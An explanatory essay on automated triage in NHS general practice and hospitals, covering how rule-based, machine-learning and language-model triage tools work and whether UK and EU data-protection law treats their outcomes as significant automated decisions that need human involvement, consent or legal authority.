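# Human oversight of automated clinical triage and the right to contest its decisions

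## How does automated triage work, and where do humans come in?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and choosing a service for each of them. Emergency department nurses do it when they decide who can wait. Receptionists and general practitioners (GPs, the family doctors of the British system) do it as requests come in by phone and online. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that triage at the first point of contact is often less about diagnosis than about what kind of request a patient has and which service should deal with it. The paper is the protocol for an evaluation that the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe are carrying out on the National Health Service (NHS).

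In automated triage, software assesses a patient's information and produces a triage outcome, which can be an urgency level, a place in a queue, a destination or a booked appointment. A person may or may not look at the outcome afterwards. The software can under-triage a patient, rating her as less urgent than her condition warrants, and she may come to harm while she waits. It can also over-triage her, rating her as more urgent than her condition warrants, which is safer for her but takes a slot or an ambulance from someone else.

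Health services and lawmakers rely on two safeguards against wrong outcomes. One is human oversight, in which a clinician can override the outcome by replacing it with another. The other is contestability, the patient's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, dispute it and get it changed. How well either safeguard works depends on where in the process a person is actually involved.

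### One request, step by step

A hypothetical 58-year-old patient wakes with fatigue, nausea and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack, but she has no chest pain and does not suspect one. She fills in her practice's online form, and the software sends her to a pharmacy.

The process starts with her own account. Depending on the product, she picks a complaint from a list or types a few sentences. Her choice matters because the software selects each follow-up question based on earlier answers. If she picks nausea, the questions will probably be about food, vomiting and stomach pain, and may never cover her jaw.

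The software then assesses the woman's risk. It checks her answers for warning signs that always call for an ambulance, then weighs the rest. Some systems also use the medical record and the service's remaining capacity, but many don't. When the University of Oxford announced a trial of a system that does use the record, it described same-day triage in general practice as relying almost entirely on the symptoms patients describe at that moment. If the woman has diabetes and used to smoke, the assessment may not include either fact.

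This produces an urgency level, such as emergency, same day or routine. A further set of rules uses the level and the type of problem to choose a destination, such as an emergency department, a GP appointment, a pharmacy or self-care advice. Low urgency and nausea lead to a pharmacy. The human check comes next, if the practice has one. A GP who reads her answers and notices her jaw symptom would probably ring her at once. Otherwise, the system sends the message.

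Shaw and colleagues cite research in which triage decisions were rarely made at a single moment, but emerged from technology, staff and office routines together. This makes the law awkward to apply, because it depends on identifying a decision and who made it.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

The three main kinds of triage software differ in how easily anyone can trace an outcome to its cause.

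The oldest kind of automated triage follows a fixed set of rules. NHS 111, England's phone and online service for urgent problems, runs on NHS Pathways, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. The same answers always lead to the same outcome, so an investigator could retrace the questions and find the point where the woman with the aching jaw took the wrong branch. Shaw and colleagues describe much of the NHS 111 process as automatic, with call handlers and clinicians involved in some cases. They add that such systems may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited.

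A machine-learning classifier computes a probability for each urgency level instead of following such a series of branches. Its developers train it on many past requests, each labelled with the urgency level they believe was correct. Someone then has to choose a threshold for acting on the probabilities. If a 3% chance of a heart problem is enough to trigger an ambulance, the system will miss few heart attacks but will send many ambulances to people with indigestion. Healthdirect, Australia's national health helpline, uses a related, probability-based design, which considers several possible conditions and refines its evaluation as the caller reports more symptoms.

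Language-model systems take in and produce free text. Patients use one of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, directly. The woman could describe her morning in her own words, so the system would at least receive the detail about her jaw. But rewording the same story can change the answer, and the model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer. Fluent advice can also be unsafe. The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases* covers a study in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

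Many products combine machine learning for some steps with clinical rules for others. Suppliers' labels do little to distinguish the two. The May 2026 version of the Oxford and RAND protocol lists Klinik, Visiba and PATCHS among tools advertised as AI, and says that it can be hard to judge how robust such tools are beyond the advertising.

### Four arrangements

For oversight, the kind of software matters less than who acts on its output. Most automated triage fits one of four arrangements.

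In the simplest arrangement, the software gives the patient a recommendation that nobody else sees. If the recommendation is to visit a pharmacist, the patient is the only human check on it. She is free to ignore the advice, but she has no particular reason to.

In the second arrangement, which the Oxford trial uses, the software ranks a queue for staff. The trial combines Visiba Triage with a Johns Hopkins University score of medical complexity, and the system passes a summary to the doctors, paramedics, pharmacists or nurses who decide what to do. One of them will read about the patient's jaw. The danger is delay, because if the software places her sixtieth out of eighty, they may not get to her until four in the afternoon.

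In a similar arrangement, the software only collects requests and a doctor triages them, so the triage is not automated. *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023), from the British doctors' trade union, the BMA, describes a practice in Wilmslow where patients fill in an online form and the on-call GP rates each request red, amber or green. The practice uses a self-booking link only after this rating. Patients would struggle to tell this from automated triage, because they see only a form and then a link.

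In the third arrangement, automatic routing or booking, the triage outcome takes effect by itself, as a confirmed appointment or a message directing the patient elsewhere. Unless the woman comes back, the practice's staff may never read what she wrote.

The fourth type is used in hospitals. The patient answers questions on a tablet in the emergency department, the software suggests an urgency level, and a nurse accepts or overrides it. Unlike the software, the nurse can see the patient and notice signs such as grey skin or sweating. King's College Hospital in London uses a system called eTriage. The Health Innovation Network, which evaluated it, describes this type of system as supporting check-in, triage and redirection. Redirection needs watching because, if the tablet sends a patient away before any nurse has seen them, the hospital is doing automatic routing, whatever the product is called.

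Nobody seems to have a good count of how common each arrangement is. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a survey of suppliers in the South East, counts 136 of the region's roughly 650 practices as using AI triage and routing, most of them through a product called Anima. That is an undercount, because participation was voluntary and two well-known suppliers, PATCHS and Rapid Health, provided no figures. The survey's category covers any tool that processes online requests and allocates them to a team, so the total combines queue ranking with automatic routing.

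### The NHS App tool

England's largest planned deployment could fall under either of those two. It is an AI triage tool in the NHS App, the health service's app for patients. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) places the first 200,000 in London.

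The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. According to NHS England, it then "either directs them to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care. In the first case the tool routes the patient automatically, and in the second it helps clinicians order the queue. NHS England gave no rule for which requests would be handled each way.

In other accounts, a clinician reviews the request. HTN reported that the tool in the Sussex trial could ask for photos as well as answers and then produced a summary, and that patients heard by phone or text message what would happen next once a clinician had reviewed it. Clow and Hope (2026), who both work on the app at NHS England, likewise promised in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* that its triage "will include clinical review". Yet in their own illustration, the app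 refers a 39-year-old man with diabetes and a four-week cough for diagnostic tests based on his answers, with no mention of a clinician. The illustration is an early prototype, so it is weak evidence. All these accounts would be consistent if clinicians review every request for now and NHS England means to let some through without review later, but that is an inference, which NHS England could clarify.

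The Sussex trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice with 23,000 patients on four sites. NHS England reported that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand just moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Any online form that people are willing to use would probably shorten the phone queue, whether or not it is good at triage. Patients will still be able to phone, which may matter a good deal, since 49% of people in a Health Foundation survey said they would use the new feature.

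### Smart Triage, and whether a human always decides

Shaw and colleagues write in the July 2026 version of their protocol that, in AI-enabled triage in the NHS, "final decisions remain subject to human review". Accounts of a product already on the market are hard to reconcile with this statement.

Smart Triage, made by the London company Rapid Health, became available inside the NHS App in early 2026. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that helps new products spread through the health service, bills it as the UK's only fully autonomous system, needing no intervention from practice staff or clinicians. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* contrasts it with the usual procedure, in which a receptionist or doctor triages requests from the practice's inbox, with a target of 24 hours. With Smart Triage, patients describe their symptoms,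 get an instant triage outcome and, if they need an appointment, choose from an average of 61 slots. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that it covers more than 200 practices and practice networks with around three million patients, or about one person in twenty in England.

In a small independent evaluation, the consultancy Unity Insights studied one practice, the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, between October 2023 and February 2024. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reported that the system allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinical intervention. Waits for appointments bookable in advance fell from 11 days to 3, and the share of patients given same-day appointments fell from 62% to 19%.

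None of this shows whether the urgency levels were right. Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (2024) lists findings about access and workload. The closest measure of quality is a 70% drop in patients who needed a repeat appointment, but the practice also lengthened appointments from 10 to 15 minutes, which could account for some of the drop. The 91% is a share of appointments, so it would exclude anyone the software sent to a pharmacy, including the woman with the aching jaw.

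The protocol and the supplier can both be right only if "human review" is read loosely. A clinician does eventually see the patient, typically three to seven days later, because patients tend to choose those slots. According to Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), clinicians also defined the urgency rules that the software follows, within clinical logic that the company maintains centrally. Practices may change where an outcome leads but not the assessment behind it. If the GPs at the woman's practice learned what had happened to her, they could presumably have staff check every pharmacy outcome from then on, but they could not make the software treat jaw pain as more urgent. Neither the later appointment nor the rule-writing is a review of her outcome before it takes effect.

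The protocol's sentence is too broad if it means that someone checks each outcome first. The May version also makes the more careful claim that systems able to route requests or allocate appointments with minimal oversight are "not currently widespread" in the NHS. One person in twenty is compatible with that. At least one product in NHS use books appointments without anyone checking first, and at one practice it did so for nine appointments in ten. It is unclear how many of the 200 or so practices run it that way, because Rapid Health offers direct booking only "where enabled". The Oxford and RAND evaluation, due to finish at the end of January 2027, may clarify some of this.

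### Before the decision or after it

Data-protection law distinguishes between meaningful human involvement and human intervention. Meaningful human involvement is a person's real influence on a decision before it is applied. A decision without it is a solely automated decision. Human intervention is a person's review of a solely automated decision, made afterwards at the patient's request. For the woman with the aching jaw, involvement would be a GP who reads her answers, doubts the pharmacy outcome and phones her. Intervention would begin only if she objected, and she has no reason to object because she thinks she has a stomach bug. Even if she did object, the review could come too late, because a heart attack does its damage within hours.

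Her case falls under three bodies of law. Data-protection law, based on a version of the General Data Protection Regulation in both the UK and the EU, governs what organisations may do with her information and when they may leave a decision about her to software. The EU AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop certain AI systems and on the organisations that use them. Medical device law controls which software with a medical purpose may be sold and what evidence of safety it needs. Of the three, only data-protection law lets a patient demand that a person review her case, and that right depends on whether sending her to a pharmacy counts as a "significant decision".

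## When is a triage outcome a significant decision?

The UK's current definition of a significant decision comes from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the General Data Protection Regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). Under Article 22A, which gives no examples, a decision is significant if it "produces a legal effect for the data subject", meaning the person the data describe, or "has a similarly significant effect for the data subject".

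The EU still uses the original Article 22 of its own GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision "produces legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Automated processing expressly includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as her health. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind Article 22 to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

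The UK and EU thresholds are nearly identical, so an argument about what counts as significant usually works in both systems, but the consequences differ. In the UK, an organisation may generally let software take a significant decision if it tells the person, lets her make representations, and gives her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A tighter restriction applies to health data. In the EU, such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. According to Rijo, the European Commission has since tried to change that reading.

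### Is there a decision at all?

Neither text defines "decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, proposes a broad definition in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) dated 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a "conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. An urgency level and a message sending a patient to a pharmacy both fit this definition easily.

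Another page of the draft, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), gives the example of hospital software that uses symptoms, medical history and demographic details to sort incoming patients into urgency categories. The ICO describes the risk prediction as profiling, and says that using it to triage patients without meaningful human involvement is ADM. Since the ICO uses that label only for significant decisions, it must think that hospital triage can be significant.

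The ICO's statement is probably the most useful official one on the subject, but it is only a few lines long. The ICO does not explain why the effect is significant, or say whether it is significant for patients at the front of the queue as well as those at the back. Nor does it address general practice, where many requests concern coughs and repeat prescriptions.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, describes it as forthcoming. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the ICO plans to publish a final version in winter 2026, according to its timetable, *Technology*. The final version will not bind courts. Until it is published, the older guidance, written for the article that Parliament has now replaced, remains available, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making,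 including profiling* (2026).

### Do rules that a human wrote escape?

The ICO's draft contains an exception that suppliers of rule-based triage may want to use. A decision has to involve some evaluation of personal information, and "just applying a rule that a human has already set" is not enough. In the ICO's example, a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, so when the terminal rejects a card, it is only carrying out the business's decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before allowing or blocking a lease, where the system makes the decision.

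NHS Pathways, the fixed series of questions behind NHS 111, looks a little like both. Its defenders could say that clinicians have already decided what should happen to a patient with nausea and no chest pain, and the software only looks up their answer. They could add that a wrong outcome means the rule is wrong, so the sensible remedy is to correct the rule for everybody rather than review one patient's case.

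That is a reasonable argument about how to fix errors, but it does not fit the ICO's exception very well. The type of a payment card does not reveal anything about its owner's circumstances. A triage tree is meant to assess how ill someone might be from a series of personal answers, and the legal definition of profiling includes analysing or predicting a person's health. The ICO also says that systems can fall under the rules without using AI or complex algorithms. It does not accept designing a system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a particular person. That point would mean very little for rule-based software if writing a triage tree counted as deciding every future case.

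A large EU case supports the same conclusion. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the software acted when drivers breached a threshold, without passing the case to a person. Somebody at Uber presumably chose the threshold, yet the authority still found that the company had made fully automated decisions. The case offers only limited support because the published summaries do not discuss a defence based on human-set rules. Uber has also appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful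 automated decision-making*.

A full triage tree therefore probably does not fall within the exception, though no court or regulator seems to have ruled on one. A practice's rule that every repeat prescription request goes to its pharmacist probably does. A form that tells anyone who ticks "crushing chest pain" to call 999 is harder to classify. The software applies a single rule written by a human, without weighing anything. But if that rule is exempt and a more careful set of questions is not, a supplier could reduce its patients' rights by making its triage cruder. A court might well reject that reading, and would be free to, because the exception appears in the ICO's draft and not in Article 22A.

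Some products combine machine learning with fixed rules. A classifier may assign the urgency level, and a rule may then convert "low urgency, nausea" into "pharmacy". It would be a mistake to treat the rule as a separate step, even though it resembles the card terminal on its own, because it can't be applied until the classifier has assessed the patient. The ICO warns that organisations that misidentify the decision are more likely to misjudge whether a human was involved at the right point.

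### When the score is already the decision

In many practices and hospitals, a member of staff acts on the software's urgency level. That urgency level may still count as more than advice. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that a credit score only informs someone else's decision.

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only passed on information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

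The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played this "determining role", the Court held that calculating it was itself a decision with at least a significant effect on the applicant. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it generally did not have, while the agency that had the explanation would not have to provide it.

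Suppose a receptionist sees each urgency level on a screen and accepts 97 out of 100. On the Court's reasoning, there is a good case that the software has made the decision before the receptionist looks at it. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020.

One weakness in the comparison is that SCHUFA and the bank were each responsible for their own use of the data, whereas a triage supplier often handles data on behalf of a practice. The practice remains the controller, the organisation responsible in law, so the patient can ask it for an explanation and the gap that worried the judges should not arise. But the practice may know no more about the supplier's weighting than the bank knew about SCHUFA's.

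The other, more important weak point is that the agreement rate doesn't show why staff agree with the software. They may rely on it, or they may have assessed the patient themselves and reached the same conclusion. A nurse who examines every patient and agrees with the software 97% of the time is not drawing strongly on it, but a receptionist who relies on it could have the same agreement rate. A hospital could learn more by having nurses record the urgency level they would assign before they see the software's, at least for a sample of patients.

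An overall acceptance rate can also mislead because staff may override some outcomes more often than others. Suppose software handles 1,000 requests and staff accept 950 of its outcomes. If all 50 overrides concern the 150 patients whom the software sent to a pharmacy, staff rejected a third of those outcomes, and the software hardly determined them. If none do, staff followed the software for all 150. The sensible figure to compare with SCHUFA is the acceptance rate for the outcome that could hurt the patient, just as the Court looked at low scores rather than all scores. The judges gave no percentage, so it is unclear how far below "almost all" the rate could fall with the ruling still applying.

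In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomed the judgment but noted that, under it, the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and not when another treats it as one factor among several. The scoring agency has to inform people before it uses their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will treat the score. Triage software has the same problem. It could be making significant decisions at one practice and only giving advice at another, and this could change during a busy week when staff stop reading the details.

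A ranked queue may be a clearer case of an automated decision than SCHUFA's credit scoring. If the software places the woman sixtieth out of eighty, a GP will eventually read her answers and decide on her care. But by then the software has already decided that she would wait until four in the afternoon, and nobody had to accept the ranking for it to take effect.

### How large must the effect be?

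According to the ICO, a decision has a legal effect if it affects a person's legal status or rights, for example by "approving or refusing access to a public service". If triage software closes a patient's request, she could argue that it has refused her access to the NHS, which is a public service. The practice would reply that a pharmacy is part of the same service, and that she has no legal right to a particular kind of appointment. The practice probably has the stronger argument unless the software turns her away altogether.

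The other limb, a similarly significant effect, is more promising for her. It covers effects with an equivalent impact on a person's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices". The ICO lists interests for organisations to consider if they are unsure, including finances, jobs, education, housing and reputation. Two of the listed interests closely describe triage, namely health (including "access to or allocation of medical interventions") and access to essential services. However, the ICO says only that a decision affecting one of these interests *may* be significant.

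The best argument against treating ordinary triage outcomes as significant decisions is that they are provisional. A bank's refusal is final for that application, whereas a patient directed to a pharmacy can phone the practice, fill in the form again or go to an emergency department. Most patients sent to a pharmacy have a minor problem and lose nothing. If all these outcomes were significant, practices would have to give notices and a right of review to many patients with minor illnesses such as colds. Those cases seem very different from the credit refusals and automated recruitment that EU lawmakers gave as examples.

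But a patient can only correct a wrong outcome if she suspects that it is wrong. The woman with the aching jaw does not, and she loses the hours in which treatment would help most. Temporary effects can also be significant, as the Uber case suggests. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case with the Dutch authority, explains that deactivation significantly affected drivers because they could not take rides or earn money while it lasted. Uber's temporary suspensions counted as well as its permanent ones. Losing a day of treatment is a different harm from losing a day's income, but it seems at least as serious.

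Whether a pharmacy outcome is significant seems to depend on who receives it. It may do no harm to a patient with a stomach bug, but a patient with a heart attack may die because of it. For decisions like this, the ICO advises an organisation to apply the safeguards to all its decisions unless it is confident that it can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't. An organisation can almost never do this in triage, because separating the seriously ill from the rest is the task it has given to the software, and the patients who most need safeguards are those the software has misclassified.

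This advice is the strongest reason for a practice to treat all its unreviewed outcomes alike. The ICO tells organisations to extend the safeguards to everyone, but that doesn't settle whether everyone's outcome is a significant decision in law. The difference could matter for health data, where the tighter restriction applies only to significant decisions.

The ICO points out that a decision with little impact on most people can be significant for someone at risk, such as a child. For example, self-care advice for a mild fever may matter little for a healthy adult but have serious consequences for a six-week-old baby.

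### Six hard cases

The table applies these arguments to six outcomes that take effect without anyone checking them first. The answers in the last column are inferences. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these outcomes.

| Triage outcome | Why it may be significant | Why it may not be | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care advice that the patient may ignore | Patients trust the advice and stay at home | Every other route to care stays open | Unclear; more likely if the advice also closes the request |
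| Referral to a pharmacy | The patient loses a GP's assessment and may not know that she needs one | A pharmacist can send her back to the GP | Probably significant |
| A lower place in the queue | The delay can do harm, and she cannot see her place | Moving down a few places may cost only minutes | Depends on the delay; significant if it can last for hours |
| An ambulance category | Minutes can decide whether she survives, and she has no equivalent alternative | A low category may suit a minor injury | Almost certainly significant |
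| A routine booking that delays urgent care | A confirmed appointment reassures her, and staff have no reason to look sooner | She can phone if she gets worse | Probably significant |
| Over-triage | She may spend a night in hospital and have tests that she does not need | She gets more care than she needs and can decline it | Unclear; more likely if she cannot easily refuse |

Self-care advice is the hardest of these outcomes to classify. The ICO says that a video service's recommendations are decisions but typically do not affect people enough to be significant. Advice to rest and drink fluids resembles a recommendation, because the patient can do something else. But most people ignore a suggested film more readily than a health service's advice, and the ICO includes effects on behaviour in its list. Whether the advice is a significant decision might depend on the design of the page. Advice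 shown above a button for requesting an appointment is a recommendation, but if the advice is the last screen and the practice never sees the request, the software has in effect refused an appointment.

Ambulance categories raise a different difficulty because a call handler usually talks to the patient, which makes the process look human. But the ICO says the rules on automated decisions still apply if a person only enters the data and the system does the rest. How much more a call handler must do for there to be enough human involvement is a separate question from how large the decision's effect is.

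The wording of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* suggests that over-triage can be a significant decision, even though the patient gets more care. The section that sets out Article 22A also has a rule for police and other law-enforcement bodies, which covers only decisions with an "adverse" effect. Article 22A leaves out that word, so Parliament seems to have meant the general rule to cover favourable decisions too. An unnecessary ambulance ride could then be significant if it led to a night in hospital, although an extra GP appointment probably would not be.

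Much of the harm from over-triage falls on other patients. If the software moves one patient up a ranked queue, it moves another down, and the second patient can argue that the ranking was also a decision about her. She would struggle to argue this if she were waiting for an ambulance that the software had sent to someone with indigestion, because Article 22A concerns a decision's effect on the person it relates to, and the decision to send that ambulance was not about her.

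### Ministers could settle some of this

Under Article 22D(2), the Secretary of State can make regulations, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament, declaring that a particular kind of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. A minister could use this power to confirm that assigning an ambulance category has such an effect, or to exempt self-care advice so that practices need not send notices to patients with minor illnesses such as colds. A minister who wanted a faster rollout of automated triage could also try to exempt pharmacy referrals, which would remove the safeguards from patients like the woman with the aching jaw.

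No such regulations for triage appear to exist yet. The power to make them covers decisions with a "similarly significant" effect but not those with a legal effect, so a patient whom the software had turned away altogether could still argue that it had refused her access to a public service.

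## May a system triage patients on its own when it uses health data?

The UK's 2025 relaxation of the rules on automated decisions makes little difference to triage, because Parliament kept a stricter rule for special category data, which includes all health data. Under Article 22B of the UK GDPR, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, software may not take a significant decision on its own if the decision is based "entirely or partly" on such data, unless the organisation meets one of two conditions. The first is the patient's explicit consent. The second is a substantial public interest, together with either a contract or legal authority.

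Triage is hard to design without health data. The woman with the aching jaw types in her symptoms, and that alone brings her request under Article 22B. The restriction applies even if the system uses only a small amount of health data, according to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance on automated decisions. The restriction can also cover inferences. If a practice treats a patient differently because its software has inferred from her age and prescriptions that she is frail, the practice is using health data, even if the inference is wrong.

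Article 22B applies only to significant decisions, but a practice can't reliably tell in advance which of its pharmacy outcomes are significant. It can offer notices and rights of review to everyone, but a prohibition is harder to handle. A practice that lets software act alone on a thousand requests may break the law in the few cases where the patient is seriously ill. To be safe, it needs to meet a condition for every request.

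### Why the usual health-care ground is not enough

Article 9 of the UK and EU GDPR forbids the use of special category data except on listed grounds. Health services usually rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. This ground lets the woman's practice store her answers, run software on them and show the result to a GP.

It does not let the software decide alone, because neither condition in Article 22B mentions it. The second condition refers only to Article 9(2)(g), the substantial public interest ground. A practice could therefore handle her data lawfully in every other respect and still break the law by sending her to a pharmacy without anyone reading her answers. The practice could lawfully use the same software on her answers if a GP made the decision.

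Patients expect a health service, but not a lender or an employer, to use their symptoms when making decisions about them, so a rule that treats all three alike may reasonably look too blunt. But practically all triage would qualify under Article 9(2)(h), so adding that ground to Article 22B would remove the restriction from the field where health data matter most. Ministers can't add it under Article 22D either, because their powers there don't extend to the conditions for using health data.

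### Can a sick patient consent freely?

Explicit consent is, in theory, the simpler condition. The patient would tick a box agreeing that software may decide where to send her. The ICO says her consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and she must be able to withdraw it. The practice has to ask for it separately from any other consent, name the type of data, and explain the system's logic and the likely consequences. A notice that said only "We use smart technology to help you faster" would not be enough. An honest notice might have to tell her that nobody will read her answers before she gets a result, and that the software can miss serious illness.

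It is harder to tell whether she is free to refuse. She feels ill and wants a doctor, and the practice controls access to one. The ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* warns that public authorities and other organisations in a position of power may be unable to show that consent is freely given. If the form won't continue until she ticks the box, her consent is probably invalid.

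The imbalance doesn't rule out consent altogether. A patient has a real choice if the form has two buttons of equal size, one for an instant decision by software and one for a decision by a member of staff, and the practice handles both kinds of request equally quickly. She has much less of a choice if the second button leads to a phone queue of forty people. Offering a real choice is expensive for the practice because it has to staff the second option. If 30 out of 100 patients choose staff, the practice needs enough people each morning to read 30 requests promptly, and it can't be sure that the number won't be 60 the next day.

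Article 22B also requires the patient's consent to cover all the personal data behind the decision. If the woman agrees to the use of her answers but not her medical record, the software has to triage her without the information that she has diabetes and used to smoke, which respects her choice but makes the triage worse. A daughter may also fill in the form for a father who is too confused to do it himself, but her tick is not his consent unless she has legal authority to act for him. Consent therefore works least well for some of the patients who most need triage, and a practice relying on it would need another route for them.

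### The contract route

The second condition has two parts, and an organisation must satisfy both. The first is that the decision is necessary for a contract between the patient and a controller, or that the law requires or authorises it.

An NHS patient generally has no contract with her GP. The practice has one with the health service, but Article 22B requires the patient to be a party, so the contract route is of little use in ordinary NHS triage.

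A private service that charges a monthly fee does have a contract with its patients, but it would still have to show that automated triage is necessary for that contract. According to the ICO, there must be no other reasonable or less intrusive way to provide what the patient paid for, though the triage need not be absolutely essential. A company that employs doctors might find this hard to show, because one of them could read the request instead. It would also need a substantial public interest, and lower staff costs are a private interest. Consent is probably the better route, since the company's customers can refuse and still use the NHS.

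### Is a general power to provide care enough?

For NHS bodies, legal authority is the most promising route. No specific law seems to authorise software to triage patients without human involvement, so much depends on how general that authority can be. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation doesn't need legislation expressly permitting automated decisions. If it has a statutory or common-law power to act, and automation is "the most reasonable and proportionate way" to achieve its purpose, it may be able to treat the decision as authorised. It should keep a record of why this is reasonable.

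On this reading, a hospital trust could make a fair case for automated triage, because its statutory purpose is to provide health services and deciding who needs care first is part of that. Statutes rarely specify who or what must carry out each step, so requiring express words would probably rule out most automated decisions by public bodies, including useful ones.

Nearly every public body has some general power, so if that were enough, the requirement of legal authority would exclude hardly anyone. A power to provide care also does not obviously include a power to decide about care without a human, and a patient who read the statute would not learn that software might make those decisions. The ICO's only worked example is of limited help because it concerns a financial organisation with a legal requirement to detect crime, which is more specific than a power to run a hospital. That organisation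 also comes across health data only occasionally, while a triage system depends on them.

GP practices can't point to powers of their own as directly as hospital trusts can, because most are independent businesses that treat NHS patients under contract. But regulations prescribe much of that contract, so a practice could argue that the law gives it the task of assessing patients. For the NHS App tool, the answer might depend on whether NHS England or the practice is the controller for the triage decision.

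Even on the ICO's generous view, automation has to be proportionate. Some practices can manage without it, as in Wilmslow, where the on-call GP rates every online request. At ten in the morning, with doctors in the building, a practice would struggle to explain why nobody could read the woman's answers. Its argument is better at three in the morning, because without the software nobody would assess her until the practice opened. But this argument is much stronger for a message telling her to call an ambulance than for one sending her to a pharmacy that is still closed, because the pharmacy decision could wait for a GP.

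### Which public interest would fit?

The second part of the condition is substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). In the UK, an organisation relying on it must meet one of 23 conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018. Most of these have nothing to do with medicine. The ICO's list includes conditions for insurance, political parties and doping in sport.

The condition called "Support for individuals with a particular disability or medical condition" is meant for not-for-profit bodies such as patient support groups, and a hospital can't use it just because its patients have medical conditions. The condition for safeguarding children and individuals at risk could apply to some patients, perhaps including a baby with a fever, but it wouldn't normally apply to an independent 58-year-old.

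That leaves "Statutory and government purposes", which covers processing necessary for a function conferred by law. It fits a hospital trust fairly well and a GP practice less well, for the same reason as before. The organisation doesn't have to justify not asking for consent, but it needs a short policy document on how it complies with data-protection law and how long it keeps the data. It must also show that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The ICO expects specific arguments about concrete benefits, including how many people benefit and by how much.

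An NHS body could point to shorter waits and to patients who get help at night. It wouldn't have to prove a benefit for each patient, because the ICO looks at the overall purpose. It would have to prove necessity, but it is unclear what must be necessary. If only the use of health data to provide care must be necessary, every hospital passes easily, and the omission of Article 9(2)(h) makes little difference to public bodies. If the absence of a human must also be necessary, few daytime services would pass. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of Article 22B, which is about decisions without humans, but the wording requires only that Article 9(2)(g) "applies", so a court could adopt either reading.

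A hospital trust that automates decisions when no clinician is available therefore has an arguable case under UK law. A GP practice that lets software send daytime patients to a pharmacy has a weak case unless it offers them a real choice and gets their explicit consent. The same would apply to direct booking through a product such as Smart Triage, at least where the booking is a significant decision. Ministers could clarify the law by making regulations under the Data Protection Act that add a condition for automated triage to the list of 23. The organisation would still need legal authority for the decision.

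### EU law and the role of national law

EU law reaches a similar result in two steps. Article 22(2) of the GDPR allows solely automated significant decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Article 22(4) then forbids basing these decisions on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented under Article 9(2)(a) or there is a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). As in the UK, the health-care ground in Article 9(2)(h) is not an exception. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must have suitable safeguards in place.

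In Germany a patient usually has a treatment contract with her doctor, even when public insurance pays. A German practice could therefore have a stronger case than an English one for using the contract exception in Article 22(2), but Article 22(4) would still require her explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

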